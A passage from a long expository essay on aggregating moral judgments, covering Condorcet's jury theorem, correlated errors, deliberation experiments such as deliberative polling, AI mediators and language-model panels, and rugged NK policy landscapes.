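The strength of competition is harder to judge. Bostrom notes that people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, so a population can behave for a while in ways that reduce its reproductive success. How long a value can last depends on how much it disadvantages those who hold it. If their hobbies had slowed the growth of the hobbyists' wealth by a tenth of a percentage point a year instead of a whole point, their share would have taken about a thousand years to fall from half to 27 per cent, instead of a hundred. Values that cause little disadvantage,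 such as politeness to customers, are probably safe for a long time. Keeping humans in control of decisions that machines can make in seconds may be a very large disadvantage, particularly for an army whose rivals have given up such control.

The third premise, that nobody will be able to set the selection criterion, is the most doubtful. In the computing scenarios, small teams did better than the single agent once they had a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value. Adding one was easy because the researchers controlled every agent. Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A singleton would stop competition from eroding values, but it would have no rivals to challenge its own moral errors, so one that formed in 1700 would probably have kept slavery.

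A less ambitious approach is to use law to make particular kinds of success unprofitable, which does not require agreement about what a good life is. American law already forbids deceptive selling, so a firm that used the worst of El and Zou's sales pitches would risk a penalty. Like the ban on footbinding, such a rule works only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it.

Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI influence are mostly stopgaps. The more profit firms lose to a limit, the more reason they have to evade it, and countries without the limit may grow richer than countries with it. But Britain gave up a profitable slave trade in 1807 while other countries continued theirs, so commercial rivalry does not always stop a country from giving up profits. The British campaigners appealed to a Parliament that could not easily ignore the public. If governments come to need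 people less, similar campaigns will be harder to win, which is a reason to settle the most important rules early.

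## Pooling many independent moral judgments

One way to settle a rule early is to ask many people what they think, without letting them confer, and count the answers. Somebody has to plan the poll, but it doesn't require gathering everyone's reasons in one place, so pooling is an attractive answer to the dispersed-knowledge objection. Unlike a debate, a vote also counts the judgment of a nurse who is sure that a rule is cruel but cannot say why.

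### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for pooling comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It rests on four assumptions:

1. There are two options, and one of them is correct.
2. Everyone has the same probability p of choosing the correct one (their competence).
3. This probability is greater than one half.
4. The votes are independent, so one person's errors do not predict another's.

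If n people vote and n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n

Each term is the probability that exactly k people are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The sum covers every case in which more than half are right. It rises with n and approaches 1.

If each voter has a competence of 0.55, a majority vote among three people is right about 57 per cent of the time, hardly better than one person alone. The majority is right about 84 per cent of the time with 101 voters, and about 99.9 per cent with 1,001. But if each voter's competence is 0.45, the majority is wrong about 84 per cent of the time with 101 voters, and adding voters makes it wrong more often.

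According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that something other than the vote makes one option correct. This need not be an eternal moral fact, so a constructivist can use the theorem, but someone who thinks a norm becomes right by winning the vote cannot.

### Shared errors

Independence is very hard to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their errors can still be correlated because the same evidence and ideas influenced them beforehand. On moral questions, they may also share interests, an upbringing and a religion. If a thousand slaveholders vote on slavery in separate booths, they don't copy one another, but they all have an income to protect and many have heard the same sermons.

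The correlation ρ measures how far two people's errors go together. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. A formula that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) credits to Philip Boland and Krishna Ladha converts N correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between votes is 0.1, 101 voters provide about as much information as 9 independent voters, and a million provide about as much as 10. If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 9 independent voters would be right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for a majority of 101 independent voters.

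Even that may be too optimistic, because the majority's accuracy also depends on why the errors are correlated. In one common model, each person copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation is the square of the probability of copying. A correlation of 0.1 therefore means that people copy the leader about a third of the time. When the leader is wrong, a voter with a competence of 0.55 is right only if they judge alone and correctly, which happens about 38 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 voters is then nearly always wrong too. Overall, the majority is right about 55 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than a single voter.

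At this level of competence, the majority of a large crowd will be wrong whenever its leader is wrong if people copy the leader more than one time in eleven. That threshold corresponds to a correlation below 0.01. With a competence of 0.7, the threshold rises to two times in seven. A scripture or a popular chatbot could have the same effect as a human leader.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for shared influences. They assume that votes are independent once one holds fixed everything the voters share, including their evidence. When that evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Larger crowds are still more accurate than smaller ones, as long as helpful evidence is more common than equally misleading evidence. But as a crowd grows, its accuracy levels off below 1, at the probability that the shared evidence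 points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way.

Suppose the evidence is helpful on 80 per cent of questions, where each person is right 65 per cent of the time, and misleading on the rest, where each is right 35 per cent of the time. One person is then right 59 per cent of the time, while the majority is right about 80 per cent of the time, whether the crowd has 101 people or a million. Only better evidence can help with the other 20 per cent of questions. If most people in Britain had known the plantations only from planters' accounts, publishing one honest description of a slave ship would have achieved more than polling more people.

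### Many options and estimates

Few moral questions have only two possible answers. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin 2001) extends Condorcet's jury theorem to any finite number of options, where the option with the most votes wins. Each voter must be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, but needn't be right more than half the time. Suppose each voter has a 24 per cent chance of choosing the best of five policies and a 19 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. A crowd of 1,001 then picks the best policy roughly 97 per cent of the time, though about three-quarters of its members choose wrongly.

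This works because the errors are spread evenly. If self-interest draws 30 per cent of people to one of the wrong policies, the crowd will probably choose that policy, and a larger crowd will choose it more reliably. Language models' errors are concentrated in this way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions with known answers, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although for 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model answered correctly.

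Other moral questions ask how much, such as what share of their income rich people should give away. A crowd can then average its estimates, and an identity links its error to the errors of its members:

(crowd's error)² = average of individual squared errors − variance of the estimates

Suppose the right share is 10 per cent, and three people say 4, 10 and 22. Their average is 12, so the crowd's squared error is 4. The individual squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, which average 60, and the variance of the estimates is 56.

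A variance is never negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. But the crowd can still do badly. If the three people say 1, 2 and 3, their squared errors average 64.7, and subtracting the variance removes only 0.7 of that. Averaging works well when errors cancel out. At a cattle fair the statistician Francis Galton visited in 1906, the middle guess of an ox's weight was within 0.8 per cent of the truth. Few of the people guessing can have wanted the ox to be heavy. But if only rich people estimate how much the rich should give away, their errors will probably run in the same direction.

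### Are people better than chance on moral questions?

We cannot tell from the votes alone whether voters are competent. Goodin points out that if 60 per cent of a large electorate supports a proposition and 40 per cent opposes it, the theorem implies that average competence is either 0.60 or 0.40. We can infer from a landslide that voters are far from guessing at random, but not whether they are reliably right or reliably wrong.

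Even if people get most moral questions right, their good record on easy questions may not carry over to the ones that remain open. Nearly everyone knows that it is wrong to torture a child for fun, and no poll is needed to settle that. The open questions are likely to be the ones where intuitions mislead people or interests bias their judgment.

The philosopher David Estlund has pressed this doubt for years, although he thinks democracy's authority depends partly on its ability to find right answers. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he holds that the jury theorem faces fatal obstacles as a defence of democracy. In a later book he rejected the competence assumption and called the theorem "too shaky a basis". Competence could fall below one half because prejudice can make people do worse than if they guessed. If natural selection left people inclined to discount outsiders,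 as Street argues, we should expect them to do worse than chance on questions about what they owe to foreigners.

Competence also depends on how a poll divides up the possible answers. Even if the right share for rich people to give away is exactly 10 per cent, most people asked about that figure will reject it, because it is one number among many. They will correctly reject almost every false claim this specific, but they will also reject almost every true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a variant of a problem that Estlund raised.

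A natural response is to poll only competent people. Estlund grants that some people may judge better than others, but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could fairly object to being ruled by them. He also argues that correctness alone does not make a law legitimate. These are good objections to giving a few people political power, but they matter less to someone who is only deciding what to believe. She can trust one friend's moral judgment more than another's without giving either authority over anyone.

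### Slavery and the missing voters

The long acceptance of slavery is the most obvious evidence against majority competence. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) cites its abolition in arguing that the average moral judgment is not inherently correct. In many slave societies, most free people would probably have approved of slavery for centuries, and polling more of them would only have made a pro-slavery result more certain.

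One reply is that such polls would have left out the slaves. Some jury theorems give this reply some support. In them, voters judge only what is good for themselves, and the majority tends to find what is good for most people, but only if everyone affected can vote. In 1860, slaves made up about 57 per cent of South Carolina's population. If they had all voted against slavery in a poll of everyone there, they would have won even if every free person had supported it.

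The reply works less well where slaves were a minority. In 1860 they made up about 13 per cent of the population of the whole United States, so about 43 per cent of free people would also have had to oppose slavery to defeat it. Majority voting also doesn't reflect how much each person has at stake. If 87 people gain 1 each from a practice and 13 people lose 50 each, self-interested voters will approve it by 87 to 13, although the group loses 563. And a slave who votes against his own enslavement may not object to slavery in general. Some freed slaves in ancient Rome went on to own slaves.

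Still, excluding slaves made free people's agreement much weaker evidence than it looked, because it removed the voters who were least likely to share the others' errors and who knew most about what slavery was like.

### Studies that pool moral judgments

Recent large-scale attempts to pool moral judgments come mostly from AI research. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, an AI system that learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most of these judgments came from educated workers in the United States. Delphi's predictions often matched what people expected, but this match measures agreement with people rather than moral truth. *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a response to the project, calls deriving norms from existing judgments "tantamount to populism without democracy", because it gives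 people no chance to argue back.

Researchers can also pool moral judgments from language models. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask others to judge their conduct. Groups of four or five models scored each dilemma from 0 to 1 for moral acceptability under five theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. An algorithm then estimated the consensus and each model's reliability together, giving more weight to the models it rated more reliable.

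Yuan and colleagues scored each model by its agreement with this consensus, and said they were seeking coherence rather than truth. Their weighting protected the consensus from random answers. When they added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random, the plain average was closer to the fake model's answers than to any real model's, while the weighted consensus hardly changed. But the same method would have rated an early abolitionist as an unreliable judge, because he disagreed with nearly everyone around him.

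In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues instead score groups of five models by how well their moral judgments match human preferences. A group could score well and still repeat any moral error that most people make.

Averaging can also make a model's values look more orderly than they are. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether five models ranked moral principles consistently, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. Four of the five seemed to have consistent and similar rankings when each model's choices were averaged over six severity levels and two presentation orders. The paper concludes that this apparent hierarchy was an artefact of the averaging.

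Better evidence about how independently models err comes from outside ethics. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. Independent voters with the same error rates would have been right on about 94 per cent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the models' votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

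Newer models may be no more independent than those. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Similar training may make models agree even more on moral questions.

None of these studies shows that pooling brings moral judgments closer to the truth. Researchers could partly test this by polling people on a moral question before and after informed reflection, using the answers they endorse on reflection as a proxy for the truth. If the initial answers of large and varied crowds predicted the considered answers better than those of small or uniform crowds, that would be some evidence for pooling.

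### Running a moral poll

Suppose a government wants to know whether its prisons should use solitary confinement. It would do better to ask a wider variety of people than to ask more people. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a religious tradition and 0.1 between traditions, 100 people from one tradition count as about 3 independent voters, while 10 people from each of ten traditions count as about 8. The government should also ask people with different interests, such as guards, victims of crime and especially former prisoners, who know what the cells are like and might be missing from a small random sample.

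Respondents should answer in writing before they see anyone else's answer or a running total. A shared briefing pack is a less obvious danger, because one mistake in it can mislead everyone. The government could commission several packs from different teams and check whether the verdict depends on which pack people read. Discussion before the vote can spread knowledge as well as error, so whether to allow it is a separate decision.

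If the government knew the probability p that each person judges correctly, and people's errors were independent, the best weight for each vote would be the logarithm of p/(1 − p). One person who is right 90 per cent of the time would then outweigh five who are right 60 per cent of the time. But nobody can measure moral competence without already knowing the answers, and using agreement with the majority as a substitute penalises reformers. Equal weights are a sensible default, except that a group whose members tend to err together should not gain influence just by being large. The government could also give more weight to people who know the relevant facts, such as how isolation affects prisoners' mental health, though knowledgeable people can still be unfair.

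A method for pooling moral judgments should ask people for their reasons. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) objects to settling moral dilemmas by majority vote and proposes a method that pools reasoning instead. Reasons can show whether people reached the same verdict in different ways or all relied on one claim that might be false.

A narrow majority is less reliable than a wide one. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Before anyone counts the votes, their majority has about a 94 per cent chance of being right, but if the vote splits 8–6, the chance falls to 84.5 per cent. Under the same assumptions, this chance depends only on the lead in votes, so a 501–499 majority is no more likely to be right than an 8–6 one.

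Some disagreement is normal, however. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time will have at least two votes on each side in about 61 per cent of cases, though their majority is almost certain to be right. Too little disagreement can be a warning sign. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 per cent of those, compared with 99.99 per cent for independent judges. Unanimity is harmless when a question is easy, so the government should compare the result with polls on questions of similar difficulty. If almost everyone in one country approves of solitary confinement while other countries are divided over it, the agreement may come from something its people share.

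Pooling moral judgments from a panel of chatbots could hide real disagreement among people. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models tend to express nearly deterministic preferences where people's are more mixed, and that their judgments vary with the language of the prompt. A government shouldn't rely on a verdict that changes when the question is translated.

The government also needs to see who voted which way. If nearly all the guards support solitary confinement and nearly all the former prisoners oppose it, the total mostly reflects how many of each the government invited. If a guard opposes the practice even though it makes her job safer, her vote is better evidence than another from someone with nothing to lose.

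## Group discussion compared with independent pooling

If a government lets guards and former prisoners talk before they vote on solitary confinement, their judgments could get better or worse. A guard who has never wondered what a month alone does to someone may learn from a man who has lived through it, but he may also hear four colleagues agree that prisoners exaggerate and keep his own doubts to himself.

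Discussion helps most when one person has noticed something and can show it to the rest. Suppose five people each have an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting that a key claim is false, and anyone who misses the error believes the claim. If they vote separately, the majority is right only when at least three have spotted the error, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. If they talk first, and anyone who has spotted the error can prove it, the group needs only one such person, and it has an 83 per cent chance of including one. But talk also spreads mistakes. If everybody adopts the most confident member's view, the group's answer depends on one person's judgement. Members who still disagree may also go along with that view to avoid an argument.

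People can rarely prove an answer to a moral question, though they can sometimes prove the factual claims behind it. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger, and the clearest experiments use factual questions because researchers can score the answers.

### Seeing other people's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues recruited 144 students in Zurich for *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). In groups of 12, the students estimated quantities such as the number of murders recorded in Switzerland in 2006, which was 198. They answered each question five times and earned money for close estimates. Between rounds they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's answers on others, and nothing on the rest.

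Students who saw other people's answers gave more similar answers themselves and became more confident, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so an official who consulted twelve such advisers would have seen them agree closely on a wrong number.

The paper's title overstates what its data show. In the earlier example of three people who guessed 4, 10 and 22 when the answer was 10, the crowd's squared error of 4 was the average individual squared error (60) minus the variance of the guesses (56). If the three had seen one another's guesses and reduced the variance to 10 without changing their average, their individual squared errors would have averaged 14 instead of 60. So when diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, individuals must have become more accurate on average. The crowd's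 estimate was no more accurate than before, and the confidence it gained was unwarranted.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that the crowd can improve too, depending on who influences whom. They put 1,040 people into online networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone answered three times and, between rounds, saw the average answer of their connections. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than the rest.

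In the equal networks, the error of the group's average fell by 10 per cent and individual errors fell by 23 per cent. In the unequal networks, the error of the average fell by 43 per cent when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it pulled the group away. Among 320 people who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, the group averages did not change significantly.

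The equal networks improved because people whose first answers were accurate changed them less. If the truth is 10, and someone who says 10 keeps her answer while someone who says 22 moves halfway towards it, their average falls from 16 to 13. But Becker found no such gain for the group average in a later experiment on financial forecasts. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends on both the shape of the network and the spread of first answers.

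The gain also requires that people who are right change their minds less easily than people who are wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that a group's accuracy depends strongly on how likely people are to answer a question confidently but wrongly. Many moral questions may be tricky in this sense. A planter in 1800 was probably more confident that slavery was right than a nephew with doubts was that it was wrong, so if they had compared answers, the nephew would have been the one to change his mind.

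### Exchanging reasons

The people in these experiments saw numbers without explanations, but in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), people could talk. At a public event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

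The comparison between groups and individuals used the 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers. The average of four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. The group answers were less biased than the averages of their members' first answers, so discussion had reduced shared errors, which averaging more people's answers would not have removed. Second answers to the four questions that nobody had discussed improved by less than 3 per cent, so extra time to think does not explain the improvement.

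Navajas and colleagues also checked whether the groups had merely found a better way to combine numbers. They simulated seven simple rules, including taking the median and following the most confident member, and the real groups beat all of them. When they repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

When pooled, the private answers people gave after the discussion were even more accurate overall than the group answers, though this varied by question. Choosing people from different groups reduced the error by a further 26 per cent, and five private answers from five different groups were together more accurate than the average of all the first answers in the hall. Discussion had made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so people from different groups still made fairly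 different errors.

This is the strongest evidence that a crowd can gain from discussion without losing the benefits of independence. But the people in the hall had no stake in the height of the Eiffel Tower, and someone who remembered how many storeys it had could settle the matter quickly. Even on factual questions, discussion doesn't reliably help. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes the contradictory findings partly to patterns of influence, since some people can sway the group more than others even in informal conversation.

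### Talking with people who already agree

Political discussion can move groups further apart. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about 60 people in Colorado into small groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in people's private answers, and members of each group disagreed less with one another.

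After talking, people tend to hold a more extreme version of the view that most of their group already held, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. It can happen without anyone being stupid or timid, because the arguments people hear depend on who is in the group. If six people each know four arguments for a treaty and one against, and no two know the same ones, then once they have shared them all, each knows 24 arguments for the treaty and 6 against.

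If there is a right answer about the treaty, the two cities cannot both have moved towards it, since they started apart and moved further apart. At least one became more confident and more mistaken. The fact that a group has talked and become more confident is therefore, on its own, little reason to trust its new view.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polling to avoid this. Researchers poll a random sample of citizens, bring them together to discuss the issues in mixed groups, and poll them again. In September 2019 Fishkin and colleagues held a deliberative poll called America in One Room, which took 523 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend. Another 844 voters stayed at home and answered the same questions.

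Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to enter legally fell from about 80 per cent to about 40. Democrats became less keen on some ambitious spending plans, and hostility between the parties fell.

| | Colorado groups | America in One Room |
|---|---|---|
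| Members | Like-minded | Varied sample of voters |
| Briefing | None | Balanced booklet, questions to experts |
| Moderators | None | Trained moderators |
| Asked to agree | Yes | No |
| Private answers before and after | Yes | Yes |
| Movement | Apart | Closer together |

The two designs differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from them alone which difference mattered. The mix of people is a good candidate because it changes which arguments come up. In a group where everyone agrees, a balanced booklet could supply some of the arguments that a more mixed group would raise. A moderator can stop one talkative member from becoming the centre of the network.

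Convergence doesn't prove improvement either. Two parties can move closer because both have learned something, or because people want to avoid conflict after spending three days together. The better evidence for America in One Room is that participants heard balanced arguments and could question experts, which makes their second answers closer to reflective endorsement than their first. However, the participants were all registered voters, so the group didn't include the undocumented immigrants whose future it discussed.

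### Groups that reach a moral verdict

Unlike America in One Room, *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019), by Joaquin Navajas and a different group of colleagues, asked participants to seek agreement. Live crowds in two countries rated how acceptable certain controversial actions were, then discussed their ratings in groups of three and tried to agree on one. The main study had 3,288 participants and a second had 582.

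Groups that agreed often contained people with extreme views but little confidence, together with someone who held a moderate view confidently. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's rating. In Becker's equal networks, by contrast, people with accurate answers changed their answers less and drew the others towards those answers. A moderate view is not always right. A confident moderate in Virginia in 1820 might have persuaded a planter and an abolitionist to agree that owners should whip their slaves less.

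Discussion can also change a verdict without changing anyone's mind. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) had groups of four or five judge moral dilemmas alone, then together, then alone again. In the dilemmas, someone breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number, for example by sacrificing one person to save several. Groups found this more acceptable than their members had individually, but the members' private judgments had not shifted afterwards.

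Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences for everyone, may think the groups judged better than the individuals, while people who believe some acts are wrong whatever the consequences will think the groups judged worse. The experiment can't show which view is correct. Keshmirian (2021) states in her dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, that she is studying what people find acceptable, not what is right.

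Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami found that people felt less stressed after judging together, which may help explain the groups' judgments. Calm may help people think, but a group also lets its members share the guilt, as traders may have done in the mouse experiment. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (2025) tested three other explanations: that groups care more about consequences, care less about moral rules, or are less reluctant to act. Only the first fitted the data. This reflects better on groups than caring less about moral rules would, though people can attend closely to consequences and still give them too much weight.

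Whatever the cause, members abandoned the verdict once the meeting ended. If members return to their own opinions as soon as they can answer privately, their unanimous verdict is poor evidence of what they would endorse on reflection. An ethics board that records only its final decision may be hiding this kind of private disagreement.

Groups also don't always shift towards the greatest total benefit. Ayumi Ueshima, Hugo Mercier and Tatsuya Kameda (2021) found that people who had discussed how to share out resources paid more attention to whoever would end up worst off.

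### AI mediators and AI panels

Deliberative polls are expensive because a moderator can attend to only one group at a time. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a cheaper substitute, a language model they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes down an opinion on a political question. The model drafts statements the whole group might accept, members criticise the one they prefer, and the model revises it.

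In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups became less divided after the process, but groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not. Tessler and colleagues also report that the revised statements gave dissenting views a prominent place instead of reflecting only the majority view.

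Tessler and colleagues trained their model to maximise the group's approval, so it selects statements for approval much as a social media feed selects posts for engagement. A statement can win approval because it captures what everyone believes on reflection, or because it is vague about the point that divides them. That approval also comes only from people in the group. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that software should strengthen the human relationships in a deliberation, not replace them. A participant who reads only a model's summaries never has to face the person whose view she rejects.

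In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of factual questions about little-known technologies before human judges. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of judges who chose the correct answer from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Judges who heard from a single AI adviser, which might be arguing for either side, did no better than before.

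Combining argument with pooling gave the best result. When several people read the debate and the researchers took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Accuracy on related questions that the debate had not covered rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant, although Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to those questions.

None of the group methods reliably helped panels of AI judges. In panels that lacked diversity, dissenting judges who were right gave up their answers more often than dissenters who were wrong corrected theirs, even though those who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels the pattern reversed. This suggests that in a uniform group, even a confident dissenter who is right may give in to the majority.

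Discussion among AI systems alone looks even less promising for moral questions. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave dilemmas to six language models, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model, which talked for six rounds. In groups, every model became more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the sake of others. Across the models, the odds of a higher acceptability rating were about 1.8 times as great in a group as alone. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that kills someone.

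The copies had the same training and read the same dilemma, so none had private experience to share, as a former prisoner would. Discussion could bring out arguments that a single copy had overlooked, but it could not pool knowledge that only some members had. The causes of the shift also seemed to vary between models. In groups, GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when the benefit was large, while Llama 3.3 became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes. A group verdict that depends so much on which model the user copied deserves little trust. These models are well behind today's best, and newer ones may behave differently, but *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that little empirical work has tested language models in deliberation.

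### Judging alone, talking, and judging alone again

The government that wants an opinion on solitary confinement does not have to choose between a poll and a debate. It could do the following:

1. Everyone reads a balanced briefing, then writes down a judgment and the main reason for it, without seeing anyone else's.
2. They discuss the question in separate groups of about five. Each group mixes people with different views and interests, and a moderator makes sure that everyone speaks. Nobody has to agree.
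3. Everyone judges again, in private.
4. The government pools the second judgments from all the groups and publishes the first ones beside them.

The order of the steps has good support on factual questions because it closely follows the Eiffel Tower experiment, where pooled second answers did best. The private second judgment also has some support on moral questions, since Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami showed that a group's verdict can differ from what its members think. The case for mixed groups and moderators is weaker because it rests largely on comparing the Colorado and America in One Room studies, which differed in too many other ways. No experiment has shown that the whole procedure makes moral judgments more accurate, and it is hard to see how one could without knowing the correct answers.

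Keeping discussion groups separate can preserve much more independence than putting everyone in one group. Suppose that after discussion, the errors of people in the same group have a correlation of 0.6, while different groups err independently. A hundred people in 20 groups of five then count as about 29 independent people. If all hundred discussed as one group with the same correlation, they would count as fewer than two.

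Even with the equivalent of 29 independent people, discussion has to raise each person's accuracy to about 59 per cent to match a hundred independent people who are each right 55 per cent of the time. An improvement of four percentage points seems achievable when some members know things that others don't, as the former prisoners do. It is less likely when everyone already knows the facts and the same self-interest sways them all. In that case, a plain poll or a different set of people may be the better choice.

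The first judgments are worth publishing because they help to show why people's views changed. The government could give some groups an initial majority in favour of solitary confinement and others a majority against. If each group moves towards its initial majority view, people are probably conforming or hearing one-sided arguments, and the first judgments may be the better guide. If nearly all the groups move against the practice, including those that began in favour, the initial majority can't explain the change. A shared mistake in the briefing still could, so the government would also need to check the reasons people give for changing their minds. If most of them mention what isolation does to a prisoner's mental health, it can check whether those claims are true.

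## Searching many moral options in parallel

Polls and discussions usually address one question at a time, but whether a prison should use solitary confinement may depend on its other policies. Ending the practice could work well if the prison has enough guards to calm disputes, but could lead to more violence if it doesn't. When policies interact like this, people can judge each change correctly on its own and still end up with a poor set of policies.

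### Two reforms that need each other

Suppose a country is considering two reforms, ending solitary confinement and hiring more guards. The table gives an invented score for each combination.

| | Few guards | More guards |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary confinement | 5 | 4 |
| No solitary confinement | 3 | 8 |

Ending solitary confinement alone lowers the score from 5 to 3, because there are too few guards to stop fights. Hiring guards alone lowers it to 4, because the money comes from prisoners' classes and the new guards still isolate anyone who causes trouble. Both reforms together score 8. A country that starts with neither, and makes only one improving change at a time, stays at 5, because its officials are right to reject each reform on its own.

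The score of 5 is a local peak, meaning that any single change to the arrangement lowers the score. Theorists call a space of social arrangements with many such peaks a rugged landscape. The idea comes from biology. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how populations evolve across such landscapes.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model shows how interaction creates the peaks. N is the number of yes-or-no features in an arrangement, and K is the number of other features that affect each feature's contribution to the score. The prison example has N = 2 and K = 1. If K is 0, each rule helps or harms regardless of the others, so improving one rule at a time always leads to the top. If K is N − 1, changing one rule changes what every rule contributes. The model draws these contributions at random, so neighbouring arrangements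 then have unrelated scores. Ten rules allow 1,024 arrangements, each with ten neighbours. Each arrangement then has a 1 in 11 chance of beating all its neighbours, so there are about 93 local peaks on average.

Real rules interact, although they are not random. Scott Page, who studies complex systems, gives an example in the *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018). If a university's students bid for places in classes, the prices show which teachers they want, which administrators can use to assign teachers well. Without the bidding, it might be better for the teachers to vote on their assignments. Interaction can also be a benefit. If the effects of the two prison reforms just added up, the reforms together would score 2 instead of 8.

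### Improving now or heading for the ideal

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the philosopher Gerald Gaus used the NK model to argue against the idea that the way off a local peak is to work out what a perfectly just society would look like and move toward it.

Gaus gives the example of a market socialist who wants markets to supply private goods but voters to decide on incomes, jobs and public goods such as roads. She scores that ideal at 100 and her own society, where officials decide on public goods and markets determine the rest, at 50. Letting voters decide on public goods would bring her society closer to the ideal, but its score might fall to 40 because the rich would sway the vote. Letting officials set incomes might raise the score to 60, but would move it further from the ideal. Gaus calls this dilemma, between improving her society now and moving it toward the ideal, The Choice.

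Nobody needs an ideal on a smooth landscape, since a series of small improvements leads to the top. An ideal could help on a rugged one, but only if people know roughly how good it is and where it lies. Gaus thinks they usually don't, because they can predict how a slightly different society would work but not a very different one. Their view of the ideal would probably also change as they moved toward it. Anyone who gives up a fairly certain improvement to pursue the ideal therefore needs a strong justification. The planners of a long reflection hope to avoid The Choice by finding the best future before anyone acts, but they too would be guessing about societies that nobody has lived in.

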